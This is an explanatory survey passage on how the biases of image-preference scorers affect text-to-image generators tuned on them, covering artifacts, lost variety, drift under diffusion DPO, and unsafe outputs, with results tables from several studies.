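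The result is a little surprising because most of the nine scorers rate an image against its prompt, and here there was no prompt. It suggests that the scorers ranked the candidates usefully by appearance alone. Yuan and colleagues didn't tune on individual scorers for this task, so the experiment can't show whether a model tuned on HPSv2's labels alone would have filled the empty spaces with clutter.

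### Biases that every scorer shares

An ensemble can cancel opposite biases, such as those of HPSv2 and PickScore, but it can't correct an error that all its members make. Hong and colleagues found both effects in a different setting. They used reinforcement learning to tune Janus-Pro, an image generator, with rewards from HPS, from an object detector called Grounding DINO, and from the two together. The combined reward gave steadier and more balanced gains than either alone, but the images were still over-saturated.

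Distorted objects appeared under every reward Hong and colleagues tried, including tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs in which only one image had such a fault and checked which image each scorer rated higher, counting ties as half.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 42% |
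| HPS | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor scored the faulty image higher more often than not. Hong and colleagues added their own scorer, ArtifactReward, which uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined its instruction automatically on about 200 example images.

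On the WISE benchmark, the generator's realism score was 0.45 with HPS alone and 0.48 with HPS and the object detector Grounding DINO. Adding ArtifactReward, which detects a fault the other two miss, raised realism to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52. Hong and colleagues trained directly on the rewards, so their experiment doesn't show how much a scorer like ArtifactReward would improve the labels in a preference dataset.

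## What the scores miss: uniform style, lost variety and unsafe content

Lost variety, unlike a malformed tennis racket, can't be seen in a single picture. A generator given the prompt "two dogs beside a green bus" can draw the same two dogs in the same pose every time, and each picture can still be attractive and match the prompt. Reward models score one image at a time, so the average score doesn't fall when the images become alike.

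Most measurements of this effect come from generators tuned directly on a scorer, either by passing the scorer's gradient into the generator or by reinforcement learning. Offline training on scorer-ranked pairs works differently, so those results only partly apply to it.

### Measuring variety against the base model

Jena and colleagues studied the trade-off between scores and variety in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL directly on PickScore or HPSv2, passing the scorer's gradient through the last denoising step. They hand-picked 40 complex Parti prompts, generated 50 images for each, and compared them with the base model's images for the same prompts and seeds.

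They used three main measures, all computed on features from an image-recognition network:

- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the average and the spread of the two sets of features.
- Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall close to some image from the tuned generator.
- Spectral distance compares only the spreads. It takes the variance of each set along its main directions, $\lambda_1^{(i)}$ and $\lambda_2^{(i)}$, and adds up $(\lambda_1^{(i)}-\lambda_2^{(i)})^2$.

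Jena and colleagues introduced the spectral distance because FID and recall penalize a change of style as well as a loss of variety. Suppose the base model's images have variances of 4 and 1 in two directions. If tuning makes every picture brighter by the same amount, the variances stay the same and the distance is 0. If the first variance shrinks to 1, the distance is 9. However, the distance doesn't distinguish a gain in spread from a loss.

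The generators tuned without a penalty for drifting from the base model had high scores but lost much of its variety. For a prompt about an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn, SDXL tuned on PickScore gave nearly the same pose and background from every seed. The tuned models also had lower CLIP scores than their base models, and their pictures looked more like cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photo.

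A penalty for drifting from the base model helped, but the right strength depended on the generator. At a penalty weight of 10, SDXL produced good images but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down. Jena and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no retraining. The base model runs the early denoising steps, which determine the overall content, and the tuned model runs the later steps, which add the details. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people found the resulting images more varied and better than those from the tuned model alone.

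The same paper proves that reward hacking is inevitable without a penalty. If the only goal is the highest expected score, the best possible generator makes only the top-scoring image for each prompt. Jena and colleagues say the proof makes no assumption about the tuning method, and they list DPO among the methods it covers. But DPO is derived from a goal that includes the drift penalty, so the proof doesn't cover DPO as long as that penalty holds.

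### Variety lost under reinforcement learning

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of variety in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. They used reinforcement learning to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium directly on PickScore or HPSv2, with and without a drift penalty. One of their measures is the Vendi score, roughly the number of clearly different images in a set. The table gives the Vendi score and the scorer's rating, which they rescaled to a 0–1 scale.

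| Generator | Scorer | Vendi: untuned | Vendi: tuned | Vendi: tuned with penalty | Rating: untuned | Rating: tuned | Rating: tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | PickScore | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| SD 1.5 | HPSv2 | 79.0 | 40.8 | 44.1 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | HPSv2 | 72.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

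Each generator lost about half of its variety in tuning, whichever scorer set the reward, and the penalty restored only 5% to 16% of what was lost. Recall fell further, to 0.07 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore. This overstates the loss of variety, because recall also falls when images change without becoming less varied. A sampling method that made the untuned model's images more varied had a recall of only 0.70.

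Liu and colleagues tried to preserve variety by adding noise to the prompt's encoding during training, rewarding differences between images for the same prompt, and updating only on groups of similar images. Their method scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning and produced more varied images, but its Vendi scores, which measure variety, were only 54% to 61% of the base models'.

### Faces, styles, layouts and light

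The Vendi score doesn't show which kind of variety a generator has lost. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark that tests for this. Its 3,200 prompts explicitly specify different faces, artistic styles, layouts or lighting, with 800 prompts for each, so a generator that draws everything the same way fails to follow them.

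FLUX.1 Dev was tuned directly on HPSv2.1 with several methods, including two forms of reinforcement learning, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. A higher number means more variety in the style, layout and light columns, but less variety in the faces column.

| Tuning | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Faces | Style | Layout | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
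| DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| Their own method on HPSv2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest HPSv2.1 score and the least variety on all four measures. Its score for variety of style fell by three quarters. Its GenEval score also fell, from 0.663 to 0.517, so its pictures followed simple prompts less well. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward restored much of the variety, which supports using several scorers, but variety of style, layout and light stayed below the untuned level.

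The faces measure comes closest of these results to testing for demographic narrowing, but it shows only that faces became more alike, not whether they became younger, paler or more often male. There is some reason to expect such a shift, because in MJ-Bench's tests PickScore gave clearly different scores to pictures that differed only in the person shown. To measure it, researchers would have to give a generator prompts that don't specify age, skin tone or gender, such as "a nurse", and compare the people it depicts before and after tuning.

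Chen and colleagues trace the collapse to the scorer. HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture for a prompt that asked for minimalism. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt of such a glossy picture, its score fell. Their method learns a correction of this kind as a vector $b$ while the generator stays frozen, and then adds it to the prompt's encoding $e$ inside the scorer. Leaving out a normalization step, the corrected encoding is

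$$\tilde e = e + (2\omega - 1)\,b$$

which is $e + 2b$ at their setting of $\omega = 1.5$. They used the corrected scorer only for direct tuning. A developer could also use it to rank candidates for a preference dataset, since it returns a score for an image and a prompt like any other scorer, but they didn't test that.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) also attributes the collapse to scorers' built-in bias toward certain styles, compositions and colours. One remedy it describes groups the images for a prompt by similarity and adds $\lambda/|C_i|$ to each image's reward, where $|C_i|$ is the size of the image's group. If six of eight images look alike, each of the six gains an extra $\lambda/6$, while an image unlike any other gains $\lambda$. This remedy works only while the generator keeps making new images, so it doesn't transfer directly to a fixed dataset.

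### Realism and texture after training on pairs

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of tuning. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, methods that optimize a score directly, such as Flow-GRPO, raised a combined HPSv3 and UnifiedReward score but made the images more uniform in style. The paper shows these results only as a plot.

In one comparison of methods that train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on preference pairs, texture was measured by how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and realism by how much higher PickScore rates an image when the prompt begins with "Realistic photo" than when it begins with "CG render". The methods often improved one aspect, such as smoothness, without a consistent gain in realism. Because the realism measure is computed from PickScore, it may share some of PickScore's biases.

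The paper's main tables give firmer evidence. DeQA, a model that rates an image's technical quality, is used here to check the preference scorers. The row for photographs shows the paper's own method, which uses a real photograph as the winner and a copy with a badly repainted region as the loser.

| Generator | Training data | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
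| SD 1.5 | 851,000 human-labelled pairs, DPO | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| SD 1.5 | 512 pairs from photographs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| SD 1.5 | Pairs made the same way from Pick-a-Pic v2 images | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 851,000 human-labelled pairs, DPO | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 512 pairs from photographs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

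Plain DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 raised every preference score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but lowered its image quality, and the same happened on the Parti prompts. People labelled the Pick-a-Pic pairs, so scorer bias can't be the cause. Chen and colleagues blame the images, since even the preferred ones often have visible faults. The problem should be at least as great when a scorer relabels the same images, as LAIR and BalancedDPO do. Syn-Pic probably reduces it by using newer images.

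The two rows for constructed pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 separate the effect of the images from that of the method. With Pick-a-Pic images as the winners, PickScore rose by 0.61 and DeQA fell by 0.02. With photographs as the winners, PickScore rose by only 0.39, but DeQA rose by 0.26. A developer looking only at preference scores would choose the model with the poorer image quality. Image quality can improve without photographs, though, since popular AI-generated pictures from the website Civitai raised DeQA by 0.31 and PickScore by 0.92.

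This method still relies on a scorer and isn't strictly offline. It uses PickScore to choose the 512 photographs, and its first training stage contrasts them with new images from the generator. When Chen and colleagues ran only the DPO stage on the finished pairs, DeQA rose to 3.93, but PickScore rose only from 20.65 to 20.74. Training on the pairs alone therefore improved image quality, but most of the gain in preference scores required the first stage.

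In a study with 18 participants, the model tuned on photographs beat untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 73% of both the anime prompts and the concept-art prompts. There were only 15 prompts of each kind, but the result suggests training on photographs didn't push the generator towards photographs alone.

### Drift with perfect labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show that diffusion DPO can damage a generator even when no label is wrong. They trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a circle inside a 32-dimensional space. Each preference pair had one point from each half of the circle, with the point on the right as the winner. DPO moved the model's output towards the right half, as intended, but the model also produced many points that weren't on the circle at all.

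Every winner in this experiment lay on the circle, so the points that fell off it come from the loss. DPO measures denoising error equally in every direction, even though moving along the circle leads to another valid point and moving away from it leads to a point absent from the training data. In a real generator, the circle corresponds to the set of natural-looking images, and leaving it produces distorted content and poor texture.

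Wang and colleagues replace the squared error $\|\delta\|^2$ with

$$R(\delta) = \|\delta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|J^\top \delta\|^2$$

where $J$ describes how the frozen generator's noise prediction changes when the noisy image changes slightly. The added term gives more weight to errors in directions where the prediction changes fast, which tend to lead off the set of natural images. With $\lambda = 0$ the loss is ordinary diffusion DPO. The change needs an extra pass through the frozen generator but only about 5% more memory.

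They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2, with its human labels, and report that ordinary DPO gradually reduces image quality and variety. Forty people each compared 50 sets of images from untuned SDXL, SDXL with DPO and SDXL with the new loss, and they preferred the new loss for realism in 78% of comparisons. All of this training was offline and against a frozen copy of the base model, so neither of those safeguards prevents drift. Replacing the human labels with a scorer's wouldn't remove the problem, because it arises even with perfect labels.

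### Why fixed pairs slow the drift

DPO's exact solution, which multiplies the base model's probability for each image by $\exp(R/\beta)$, shows how variety trades off against score. Suppose the base model makes four kinds of image equally often, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Strength of penalty | Share of each kind | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |
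| $\beta = 1$ | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 2.6 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 98%, 2%, 0%, 0% | 1.1 |

The last column measures variety as the exponential of the distribution's entropy, the idea behind the Vendi score. Variety falls at any finite $\beta$, even if the scorer is always right. If the scorer is biased, its bias also determines which kind of image remains.

Reinforcement learning can easily reduce the variety of images a generator makes. Liu and colleagues point out that both the reward and the penalty apply only to images that the current generator produces. Once the generator stops making some kind of image, training no longer penalizes its absence, so nothing brings it back.

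Fixed pairs limit this because the generator trains on the same winners and losers throughout, including kinds of image it has almost stopped making. The scorer also rated only images that existed before tuning began, so the generator can't search for new ones that exploit the scorer's errors. The score gains are smaller as a result. Direct tuning raised HPSv2.1 by 0.05 to 0.06 on FLUX.1 Dev, while LAIR raised HPSv2 by about 0.01 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The generators and scorer versions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that offline training loses less variety than the half lost with reinforcement learning.

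The frozen copy is a limited safeguard because it constrains the generator only on images in the dataset and doesn't penalize changes elsewhere. When the scorer's labels are consistent, the DPO loss also sets no limit on the gap in implicit reward, so longer training behaves more like training with a smaller $\beta$. CaPO's finite targets address this, while BalancedDPO's moving reference makes it worse.

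A fixed dataset can also teach a uniform style. If HPSv2 picks the most vivid of 16 candidates for each of 50,000 prompts, the winners share a look unrelated to the prompts, and the generator learns to apply it everywhere. In one measured case, VideoCrafter2 made stiller clips after VideoDPO training on scorer-ranked pairs.

A direct test on image generators would take little compute. Researchers could use a model tuned on Syn-Pic or with CaPO to generate 50 images for each of 40 prompts, as Jena and colleagues did, and compare the variety of those images with that of the base model's.

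### Unsafe images from harmless prompts

Jena and colleagues noticed that generators tuned on PickScore made more unsafe images than those tuned on HPSv2, even when the prompts were harmless. They don't give a rate for the difference, and they tuned directly on the scores rather than on ranked pairs. They trace the difference to the scorers' training data. The developers of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, removed users who made sexual images, but many sexual prompts remained. The prompts in HPSv2's data were rewritten with ChatGPT, which also removed much of the unsafe content.

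The explanation is plausible because users who wrote sexual prompts presumably chose the more explicit of two images, and PickScore could have learned to reward nudity in general. Jena and colleagues describe a single set of 50,000 tuning prompts, taken from Pick-a-Pic, so the difference seems to come from the scorers, not the tuning prompts.

With preference pairs, the effect of PickScore's tendency to favour revealing pictures depends on what the candidates show. A base model rarely makes a revealing picture for a harmless prompt, so PickScore can seldom rank one first. A generator tuned directly on PickScore, however, can move towards such pictures step by step. Datasets built from Pick-a-Pic have a more direct source of unsafe content. LAIR uses its images. Syn-Pic reuses its prompts, so any sexual prompts left in the list produce sexual candidates.

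Filtering the prompts removes those candidates but doesn't change the scorer, and one that scores revealing pictures higher will still do so among the candidates for harmless prompts. The comparison with HPSv2 suggests that cleaning the scorer's training data helps more, but the scorer still doesn't measure safety. In MJ-Bench, HPSv2.1 gave the higher score to the uncovered version of a sexual image about as often as PickScore did.

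Adding a safety scorer to an ensemble may do little if it has only one vote. Suppose Syn-Pic's five scorers all rank a revealing picture first of four and a modest one second, and a sixth scorer, for safety, ranks the modest one first and the revealing one last. The revealing picture still wins, with 15 of its 18 comparisons to the modest one's 13.

CaPO's frontiers would give a safety scorer more influence. The image it rates lowest would always lie on the lower frontier, so it would probably never be a winner. But if three of 16 candidates are unsafe, the other two unsafe images could still win.

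Checking every candidate before ranking and never letting an unsafe image win would be safer than treating safety as one vote in the ranking. Keeping unsafe images as losers, paired with safe winners, would also teach the generator to avoid them, which deleting them wouldn't. This method relies on the safety checker, and even GPT-4o left about two thirds of MJ-Bench's safety pairs undecided.
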